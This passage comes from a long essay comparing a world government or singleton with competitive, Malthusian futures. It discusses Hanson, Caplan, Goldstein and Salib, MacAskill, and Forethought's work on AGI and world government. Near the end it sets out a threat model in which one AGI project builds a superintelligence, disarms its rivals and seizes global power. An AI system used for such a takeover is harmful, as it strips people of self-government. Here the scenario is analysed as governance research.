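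- independent expeditions settle other stars, and cultures multiply and compete again
- a catastrophe prevents any new civilisation from arising in the half billion years for which Earth can still support advanced life
- expeditions leave, but Earth's government controls them permanently
- Earth's government becomes practically immortal and lets nobody leave

Hanson thinks that controlling distant settlers would be extremely hard and that a large enough catastrophe is unlikely, so he sees the immortal government as the greatest danger. The lack of visible alien civilizations is hardly evidence for this, because we would also see none if life almost never got started.

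The government would have a reason for the ban, since the settlers' descendants might become powerful and very strange, and might one day return to contest control of Earth. Commenters on another of Hanson's posts compared such a ban with Ming China's decision to give up long voyages after sending huge fleets as far as East Africa in the early fifteenth century. A similar decision had much less effect in divided Europe, where the king of Portugal turned Columbus down but the rulers of Spain paid for his voyage.

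A ban would have to work for an extraordinarily long time, because a single successful expedition could defeat it. To have an even chance of stopping everyone for half a billion years, a government would have to keep its risk of failure to about one in seven million per century. A commenter doubted that any of the bad outcomes could last that long, and expected civilisation to get more attempts.

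Hanson answers that once technology stops improving, a government no longer needs to be flexible and only has to maintain its power. He adds that if one civilisation falls, the same trends will probably push the next towards a world government. That may well be true, but each collapse would also give people a chance to leave before the next world government took control. The ban is therefore a serious worry only if governments stop decaying, and in his other post Hanson gives reasons to doubt that they will.

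A permanent ban would lose practically everything outside the solar system, but a temporary one would lose little. In an expansion that could reach 15 billion light-years, settlers who started ten million years late would end up about ten million light-years behind and lose roughly 0.2 percent of the volume they could otherwise have settled. Such a delay might even be wise if it gave people time to agree on rules that prevented the colonisation race.

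The planetary scientist Ian Crawford disagrees with Hanson about what a world government would want. In *Space, World Government, and a ‘Vast Future’ for Humanity*, Crawford (2017) supports both world government and space exploration. He has argued elsewhere that a united world might need exploration to avoid stagnation, and that perhaps only a united world could afford it on a large enough scale. This is a good reason for a far-sighted government to explore, but it could do so using only ships it controlled, without letting independent settlers go.

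### Cultural drift and competent government

Hanson's more recent worry is "cultural drift", his term for changes in a culture's values that selection no longer keeps adaptive. In the past, there were many separate cultures, and those with harmful habits tended to shrink, lose wars or copy their neighbours. An interview in The Generalist describes today's single world culture as a historical anomaly. Values now change quickly, and few independent cultures remain to show which changes were mistakes. Hanson put the idea in the title of a September 2026 post, "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift".

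Suppose that in each generation a culture has a 30 percent chance of improving by one point and a 70 percent chance of getting worse by one point. A single world culture then loses 0.4 points per generation on average. If ten cultures all copy the best one at the end of each generation, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one has improved, so they gain about 0.94 points on average. This assumes that people can tell which culture is doing best and are willing to copy it. In the past, famine and conquest often determined which cultures survived, and people in the losing cultures suffered greatly.

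Maladaptive values need not be bad for the people who hold them, but Hanson thinks the drift will eventually threaten society's survival. He hopes to fix the problem with futarchy, a form of government he invented in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies. Citizens first agree on a measure of how well society is doing. Traders then bet on what that measure will be with and without each proposed policy. The market later cancels the bets on the option the government rejects. If traders expect a score of 105 with the policy and 100 without it, the policy becomes law. According to The Generalist, several cryptocurrency organisations and an Indian health agency are testing the idea, which is still a long way from governing a country.

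Hanson opposes large governments mainly on practical rather than moral grounds. As he explains in *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he thinks existing governments are not very competent and the problems they are meant to solve are less severe than people suppose. If futarchy worked as well as he hopes, his objection about incompetence would no longer apply, and he admits that we would then get much more government, perhaps including a world government.

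In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says he had overlooked the most worrying possibility, that a world government might be capable but have bad values. Decay, suicide and a ban on colonisation had seemed remote to him because present forms of government could not manage a whole world and would probably not last long if they tried. A futarchy might manage it. It might take us to the stars if its goal required civilisation to survive and grow, but if its goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible and please its residents in the meantime, it might suppress every rival while humanity shrank comfortably towards extinction.

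Low fertility could slowly drive humanity extinct without any disaster or vote for extinction. If women had 1.4 children on average, each generation would be about two thirds the size of the last. A population of ten billion would fall to about 170 million after ten generations and to 16 people after fifty, or roughly 1,500 years.

But Hanson also expects groups with large families, such as the Hutterites, to grow until incomes fall to subsistence. Both forecasts can be right only if the world government stops those groups from growing, which would take the same powers as preventing a Malthusian future. If it held everyone to just over two children per couple, the population would stay constant and could remain rich, while a limit of 1.4 would eventually lead to extinction. A singleton that controls population must therefore keep the birth rate close to replacement for as long as it rules.

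One reader thought that a worldwide vote would probably choose comfortable goals. The reader argued that shared objectives such as the United Nations' development goals already favour stability and comfort, and that a futarchy would only pursue them more efficiently. Another reader asked why Hanson fears a world futarchy with bad goals but worries so little about machines with bad goals, which could set up equally effective institutions. Hanson replied that many risks come from any kind of descendant, and that few are specific to machines.

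*Dangers of Competent Governance* is more hopeful about a world with several competent governments. Places with bad goals would deteriorate faster and places with good ones could reverse their drift, which Hanson thinks would help adaptation in the long run, after a possibly painful transition. This depends on having several independent places, so it is also an argument against a world government. If each place has a 30 percent chance of choosing an adaptive goal, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 97 percent, compared with 30 percent for a single world government.

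### How would a bad world government end?

Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" gives a related reason to keep several governments. He wrote it for a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, and summarised it on Econlib (2005). The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or we have been lucky.

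Caplan thinks totalitarian states last only if each leader's successor is equally committed. But a totalitarian state with freer neighbours has to let its future leaders learn from them, or it falls dangerously far behind, and what those leaders learn may destroy their faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant without being overtaken. Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any political movement towards world government.

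If leaders rule for 20 years each, and each succession has a 50 percent chance of ending the regime, the regime has only a 3 percent chance of lasting a century. If removing the outside world cuts the risk per succession to 10 percent, the regime's chance of lasting a century rises to 59 percent, but its chance of lasting a thousand years is still only about 0.5 percent. A tyranny would therefore probably not last for millions of years unless it could choose successors almost perfectly or had a ruler who never died.

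Readers disagreed about how isolation would affect a world government. One compared such a government to ancient Egypt, which lasted for thousands of years with little outside pressure to change, and thought it would have the same problem because nobody would know of anything better. Another replied that a world government would also lack a foreign enemy, the excuse dictators commonly use to seize extraordinary powers. He thought a carefully planned constitution would make tyranny less likely. A third answered that governments already ignore their constitutional limits, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere to go.

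A world government would have no foreign enemies for a would-be dictator to exploit, but that is only a small comfort, because a dictator can invent enemies at home. The lack of anywhere to flee seems more important. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* makes this argument from an unusual position, since it is critical of nationalism and supports free trade and largely open borders. It opposes a global state for the same reasons, because people could hardly escape one. Moving to a better-governed country protects people even when their votes do not. However, a world government that left most laws to its regions and guaranteed everyone the right to move between them could offer more choice than today's closed borders, except on matters covered by its own rules.

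### What benevolence rules out

A singleton that is benevolent by definition is not a tyranny, at least at first. How many of Hanson's other worries still apply depends on what "benevolent" means.

A singleton that pursued the impartial good on the total view would not let a happy population shrink to nothing or permanently give up settling space. One that preserved our present values might do both if those values include small families and a preference for safety. One that only enforced a few rules would let people leave and have as many children as they liked, but it would not correct a worldwide culture that was drifting towards collapse. A singleton that aimed only to reduce suffering, as negative utilitarians believe benevolence requires, might end civilisation on principle.

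Even a benevolent government can decay, because its laws can grow too complicated for it to act on its good intentions. In the earlier gamble, if decay cut the value of a benevolent singleton from 100 to 60, the chance of benevolence needed to break even would rise from 0.47 to 0.64.

Supporters of a singleton can answer that it need not have human weaknesses. A machine would not grow old, and its successor could be an exact copy, so it might keep good aims for far longer than any dynasty. But by Caplan's argument, this permanence is also a danger, because a machine with bad aims would never die and be succeeded by someone milder. Machines can also decay, and software is one of Hanson's main examples. Human programmers cause much of that decay by making hurried changes, and a more capable machine might maintain itself better. But it would still have to change its own workings whenever circumstances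 changed, without breaking anything that depended on them.

A singleton could also allow competition within itself. Hanson notes that governments often do this on a small scale, and a world government could let its regions try different laws and copy whatever worked best. That would supply much of the feedback he thinks a single world culture lacks. But the central government would have no counterpart to compare itself with, and it would have to accept results that embarrassed it. If a region prospered by ignoring a central rule, a benevolent singleton would need to consider whether the rule was wrong before punishing the region.

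## Divided power under common rules

Some writers reject both a single ruler and unrestrained competition, and prefer many powers with shared institutions. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in detail that markets under democratic government should still run civilisation after it has spread to the stars. They imagine countless planets of humans and machines that trade with one another and belong to federations within larger federations. Wider federations demand less of their members, and the widest have only the basic rules needed for peaceful relations.

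### Why institutions come first

Goldstein and Salib doubt that anyone can say today what the best future looks like, so they ask which institutions are most likely to lead to good futures. They cite Karl Marx as a warning. He saw that early industry was holding down wages and concentrating capital, and he predicted a crisis that only a new kind of society could end. Instead, property rights and free contracts kept the economy growing, voters built welfare states, and wages rose far above those of his time. Nobody could have planned this in detail, since a nineteenth-century coal miner could not have imagined the job of an ultrasound technician.

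The example does less to ease Malthus's worry than Marx's. Wages probably rose partly because people had fewer children as they became richer, so population did not grow fast enough to absorb the gains. The copying of software minds need not slow in a similar way.

Goldstein and Salib argue that much of the information an economy depends on is knowledge people cannot put into words, and that they reveal it only when they choose between goods at different prices. Markets also reward invention, and under ideal conditions a competitive market is "Pareto efficient", meaning that no change could help one person without hurting another. Goldstein and Salib conclude that even a superintelligent planner could not, in principle, do better than a market, except perhaps by having lower running costs.

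However, Pareto efficiency compares different arrangements for the same people. In the earlier table, the world of 400 people at subsistence and the world of 178 people on higher incomes contain different people, so both could be Pareto efficient. A market can therefore work perfectly and still lead to a Malthusian future. Goldstein and Salib accept part of this, noting that consumption per person might not be astronomically higher than today's if population keeps growing.

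One of their arguments for democracy comes from selectorate theory, a model of how leaders stay in power. Suppose the leader of a country of 1,000 people has 100 units to spend, either on paying supporters or on a public project worth 2 units to each person. A dictator who needs only ten supporters can pay them 10 units each, so he skips the project. A leader who needs 501 votes could pay each supporter only about 0.2 units, so the project wins more loyalty. The same reasoning should hold in a much larger electorate.

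Democracy also makes promises credible. Rich elites who fear a revolution may offer to share their wealth, but the poor know that the elites may go back on the offer once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the offer much harder to withdraw. Finally, voters can remove a bad government even if they don't know what a good one would do. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more when rulers live for centuries and nobody knows which policies suit an unfamiliar world.

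### Resisting takeover and competition

Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights make it harder for anyone to take complete control. Goldstein and Salib cite this in arguing against a 2022 paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, which warns that advanced AI could lock in one set of values indefinitely. The paper assumes a "dominant institution" with unchallenged economic and military power. No such institution has existed, and Goldstein and Salib see no reason why states used to pluralism would agree to create one.

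Goldstein and Salib rely mainly on taxes to counter the effects of competition. If machines push human wages below subsistence, voters can tax the machines' owners and share the proceeds. Critics fear that a government with this income would stop listening to its citizens, as some oil states have. Goldstein and Salib answer that those states own the oil and need few people to extract it, while a government that taxes privately owned machines depends on the owners' cooperation. They add that if one company owned all the machines, a majority could vote to seize it. That may be true while the majority controls the police and the army, but it is less convincing if the company's machines also do the fighting.

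Letting machines vote is a harder problem, because whoever could buy the most computing power could create the most voters. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying votes to machines that merely do what their owners want. For other machines, Goldstein and Salib suggest capping their total share of the vote, limiting their reproduction, or requiring some random variation in the political views of new machines. Many of these rules would have to be constitutional, so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them.

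Only a limit on reproduction would also protect incomes. If machines could never have more than a third of the vote, they could multiply a thousandfold without taking power, but their wages would still fall to subsistence. Humans would be safe and rich, while the machines would be poor and permanently outvoted. Goldstein and Salib say that the right choice of rules depends partly on whether machines have welfare that matters.

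Their treatment of space is the weakest part of the proposal. They respond to the fear that a few early settlers will own everything by pointing out that Rockefeller and Carnegie once led the oil and steel industries, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. They argue that trade moves resources to whoever values them most, so they would accept even a rule that whoever seizes a resource keeps it. In Hanson's model, that rule drives the race for the stars. By the contest formula used earlier, ten equal rivals would spend 90 percent of the prize on winning it, leaving only 10 percent that later trade could redistribute. Assigning the stars to owners in advance would prevent the race, but someone would have to enforce the owners' claims across light-years.

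### If the best futures are a narrow target

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) is much less confident that a free and rich society would turn out well enough. He puts our chance of surviving this century above 80 percent but expects the future, if we survive, to be less than 10 percent as good as it could feasibly be. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 percent, removing every risk to survival would add 2 percent of the best feasible future's value, while perfecting the futures in which we survive would add 72 percent.

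*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) explains the series' pessimism with a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all happy, free and at peace. It argues that even this world could lose most of the possible value without its inhabitants noticing. On the total view, its population might be far too small. Its people might own digital minds as property, which could be a grave wrong even if those minds enjoyed their work. Or digital minds might have full voting rights and outnumber everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values matter in a special way. People could also be wrong about welfare and, for example, fill the universe with blissful minds that have no knowledge or friends.

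Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. A civilisation that got each of ten factors 90 percent right would achieve only about 35 percent of the possible value, and a zero on any one factor would make the total zero.

This makes it matter much more who decides, because ordinary decency is no longer enough. In the earlier gamble, a benevolent singleton was worth 100, a bad one −50 and the alternative 20. If a decent but slightly mistaken ruler achieved only 35, the chance of getting such a ruler would have to be 0.82, rather than 0.47, for the gamble to break even. But a narrow target probably makes the alternative worse too, since a world of many powers can also miss it.

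Even a world dictator might do very well if everyone who thought long enough reached the right moral view and acted on it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay in the series, reports that a surprising number of early readers believed people would converge in this way. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree. They argue that if there is an objective moral truth, it may strike most people as so strange that they will avoid learning it or refuse to act on it. If there is no such truth, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same view. Two people could both become utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best to create.

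The current agreement on health, wealth and freedom is weak evidence of convergence, because these things are useful for almost any goal. Better technology would let people pursue their ultimate goals more directly, and their ideals could then move further apart.

### Trading between values

If people do not converge, they may still be able to trade. Suppose most people want a comfortable human civilisation and a few want to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the minority. The majority would give up nearly all the stars within reach, but both groups would get almost everything they wanted.

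This works because the majority is easy to satisfy. When two groups each want as much of everything as possible and neither values what the other would do with it, they have little to trade. Goldstein and Salib object that such groups could specialise, with one studying propulsion and the other computing, so that both reach more galaxies before the expansion of space puts them out of reach. That gain does not answer the main worry, because if cooperation increased each group's half of the universe from 50 to 55 units, each would still consider the other's 55 a waste.

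Trade also requires that someone who holds the right view take part. If one person in a thousand holds it, a ruler chosen at random has a 0.1 percent chance of holding it, while a random assembly of 10,000 is almost certain to include at least one person who does. This is the essay's main objection to concentrated power, and it applies to well-meaning rulers as much as to cruel ones. But sharing power among many people is not always safer for minorities. As Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* points out, a majority might ban the best goods, much as rich countries now ban drugs that a hedonist might value highly.

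Threats are the other danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to torture animals unless he gives her part of his wealth. Carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of a world where many powers bargain. If 1 percent of all resources went to carrying out threats, and each unit did 99 times as much harm as a unit used well did good, the harm would cancel all the good done with the other 99 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that a legal system able to prevent such threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone. It would also need to reach everywhere, so their worry supports common rules that can be enforced.

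MacAskill expects that if we survive, the future will achieve 5 to 10 percent of its potential. He wants to aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. Goldstein and Salib worry that this aim could justify a coup. In their example, a coup by a small group with good morals has a 20 percent chance of producing a future worth 50 percent of the maximum, while a liberal order is certain to produce one worth 45 percent. The coup has an expected value of only 10 percent, but it is the only option that could reach 50 percent.

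The example depends on how well the liberal order would do. If a failed coup is worth 0, the coup needs a 90 percent chance of success to match a liberal order worth 45, but only a 20 percent chance to match one worth 10, the top of MacAskill's range. If a failed coup leaves a tyranny worth −50, the chance needed to match a liberal order worth 10 rises to 60 percent. MacAskill lists reducing the concentration of power among the most promising things to work on.

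### How one project could become a world government

Goldstein and Salib doubt that states would agree to create a dominant institution. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how one could arise without their agreement. In its scenario, one project is the first to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). The project can reliably control the AI's aims, and its board chooses them. If the AI then speeds up AI research, the project may soon have a superintelligence, which it could use to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm its rivals and claim the resources of space. The board would then choose whether to give power back to everyone else.

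An AI project's chance of ending up ruling the world depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts, and whether the project needs anything from outsiders. A private company has the lowest chance, because its own government could take it over. A government project would face only foreign threats, such as war or the loss of essential chip-making equipment. A group of allied governments that controlled the whole supply chain would have the least to fear.

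So the kind of project that could most easily become a world government is also the kind that Forethought would prefer to see become one. If the first AGI project is going to rule, Forethought would want:

- governments to lead it, because company law is not designed to control political power
- several countries to share it, so that others can resist if one becomes authoritarian
- democracies to run it, partly because the United States would be unlikely to accept a vote of the whole world
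- its founding agreement to expire after a set number of years, as the early agreements for the satellite organisation Intelsat did
- each member to have a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries do not get too many
- countries outside the project to receive large benefits and credible guarantees of their independence

Forethought presents these as weakly held suggestions from unfinished work, and does not claim that they are desirable all things considered.

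The fixed votes would stop a country from taking control by growing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Suppose one member has 300 million people and 60 percent of the votes, and another has 200 million people and 40 percent. If the second grows to 20 billion, it still cannot outvote the first, and each of its citizens has only a hundredth as much voting power as a citizen of the first. Fixed votes remove one reason for a country to grow its population, but they do not keep incomes from falling if it grows anyway.

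The expiry date has the same weakness as Shulman's singleton that dissolves itself. Whoever controls the superintelligence when the agreement ends must be willing to negotiate a new one. Sharing control among several governments could help. If each of the five members has an even chance of wanting to cling to power, and the project can do so only if all five agree, the chance that they all agree is about 3 percent. But all five would be tempted by the same prize, so their decisions would hardly be independent.

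### Would a ban bring a singleton closer?

A treaty that banned superintelligence would prevent this kind of takeover, at least while it held. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes an international body to monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. A related proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), would still let people use current AI systems that are safe.

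The Foresight Institute organised a conversation about the risks between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Mark Miller. Its page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, describes Yudkowsky as warning of catastrophe if nobody controls AGI, and Miller as wanting to decentralise power and preserve human institutions. An unsigned summary quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* (2025) says that Yudkowsky wants a treaty that forbids anyone to build superintelligence, and that Miller thinks such a pause would make a singleton, which he regards as the greatest danger, more likely.

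A ban on AI development could lead to a singleton in at least two ways. The body that enforced the ban might acquire enough power to rule. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that the global government needed for a worldwide ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Or the ban might stop everyone except one secret project, which would then have no close rivals. But a ban that was short or easy to evade could also make a singleton less likely, by giving more groups time to catch up.

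Even if Miller is right about the effect, the treaty might still be worthwhile. Suppose that without a treaty there is a 60 percent chance of a catastrophe worth 0 and a 40 percent chance of a divided world worth 50, for an average of 20. Suppose a treaty cuts the chance of catastrophe to 10 percent, leaves the chance of a divided world at 40 percent, and creates a 50 percent chance of a singleton. If the singleton is worth 0, the average is still 20. If it is worth 20, the treaty is better, with an average of 30. If it is worth −50, the treaty is much worse, with an average of −5. Miller therefore has to show that a singleton created by the treaty would be at least as bad as the catastrophe the treaty prevents.

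His alternative resembles that of Goldstein and Salib. In an earlier talk, *Mark S. Miller* (Foresight Institute), he treats civilisation as the superintelligence that matters and points out that people already have experience aligning organisations with their goals. But much of that experience comes from organisations that answer to a court or government, so it does not show that many powers could stay safe without common rules.

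### Are enforced common rules a singleton?

Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be securely supreme and to control matters such as taxation and territory. A federation that enforced a population limit everywhere would need to be supreme in this sense, because a member that could leave could also abandon the limit. If it also secured property everywhere, it would determine who held which territory. Such a federation would be a singleton even if it had a thousand parliaments and no president. Yudkowsky's fallback of uploaded minds under one constitution would also be a singleton.

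A treaty body that only inspected computer chips would not be a singleton, since it would not control taxes or land. A federation that secured property everywhere but did not limit reproduction could be a singleton, yet a Malthusian future could still arise under it.

A supporter of worldwide liberal institutions may therefore be defending a kind of singleton while opposing a single ruler. The comparison with a Malthusian future then depends on how dividing power changes the best and worst outcomes. Compromise might lower the best outcome, say from 100 to 60, because no moral view is fully put into practice. Separate courts and elections might also prevent the worst abuses, raising the bad outcome from −50 to 0. If the Malthusian future is still worth 20, the chance of a good outcome needed to break even falls from 0.47 to 0.33. A divided singleton can thus be the better gamble even if it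 could never be as good as a perfect ruler.

A system of divided power under common rules would still have no outside rival to reveal its mistakes, so Hanson's worry about decay would apply. Correcting errors also conflicts with preventing overpopulation. Goldstein and Salib value democracy partly because voters can reverse any policy, but voters could not easily undo the effects of repealing a limit on copying. An em whose copies doubled daily could become a billion ems within a month, hardware permitting, long before the next election. The limit would therefore have to be very hard to repeal, which would make a badly chosen limit just as hard to correct.

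The federation that Goldstein and Salib describe is probably not a singleton. Its rules become weaker as its reach grows, and they imagine large parts of the settled universe, but not all of it, accepting the basic rules. But a population limit has to be strongest at the widest level, because any group outside the limit can keep growing.

### Avoiding subsistence without a singleton

Even if the rules do not reach everywhere, the typical person can still be well off if the federation is large and secure enough. Suppose it holds 99 percent of all resources and keeps incomes at three times subsistence, while outsiders multiply until they reach subsistence. In the earlier model, with a = 0.5, the outsiders would have nine times as many people per unit of resources but would make up only about 8 percent of the population. If their share of resources rose to 10 percent, they would make up half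 the population.

Strong defences, one of Assadi's three conditions, could stop the outsiders from taking more land by force, but they might still buy it on an open market. If their wealth grew by 5 percent a year and the federation's by 4 percent, as in the example of the eudaemonic agents, their share of total wealth would rise from 1 to 10 percent in about 250 years. The federation could restrict land sales or tax the buyers, but it would then give up some of the free trade that Goldstein and Salib want to preserve.

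Redistribution would not be enough either. As Bostrom's clans showed, sharing wealth without limiting reproduction eventually makes everyone poor. Each member state would need its own limit, as well as a way to stop people from moving to places without one and multiplying there.

Invention could help for as long as it continued. With a = 0.5 and fixed resources, a population that grows by 2 percent a year keeps its income steady if technology improves by about 1 percent a year. That rate is modest, and Goldstein and Salib think new ideas might never run out. But if the population doubled every year, technology would have to improve by 41 percent a year, and if ems doubled daily, by 41 percent a day.
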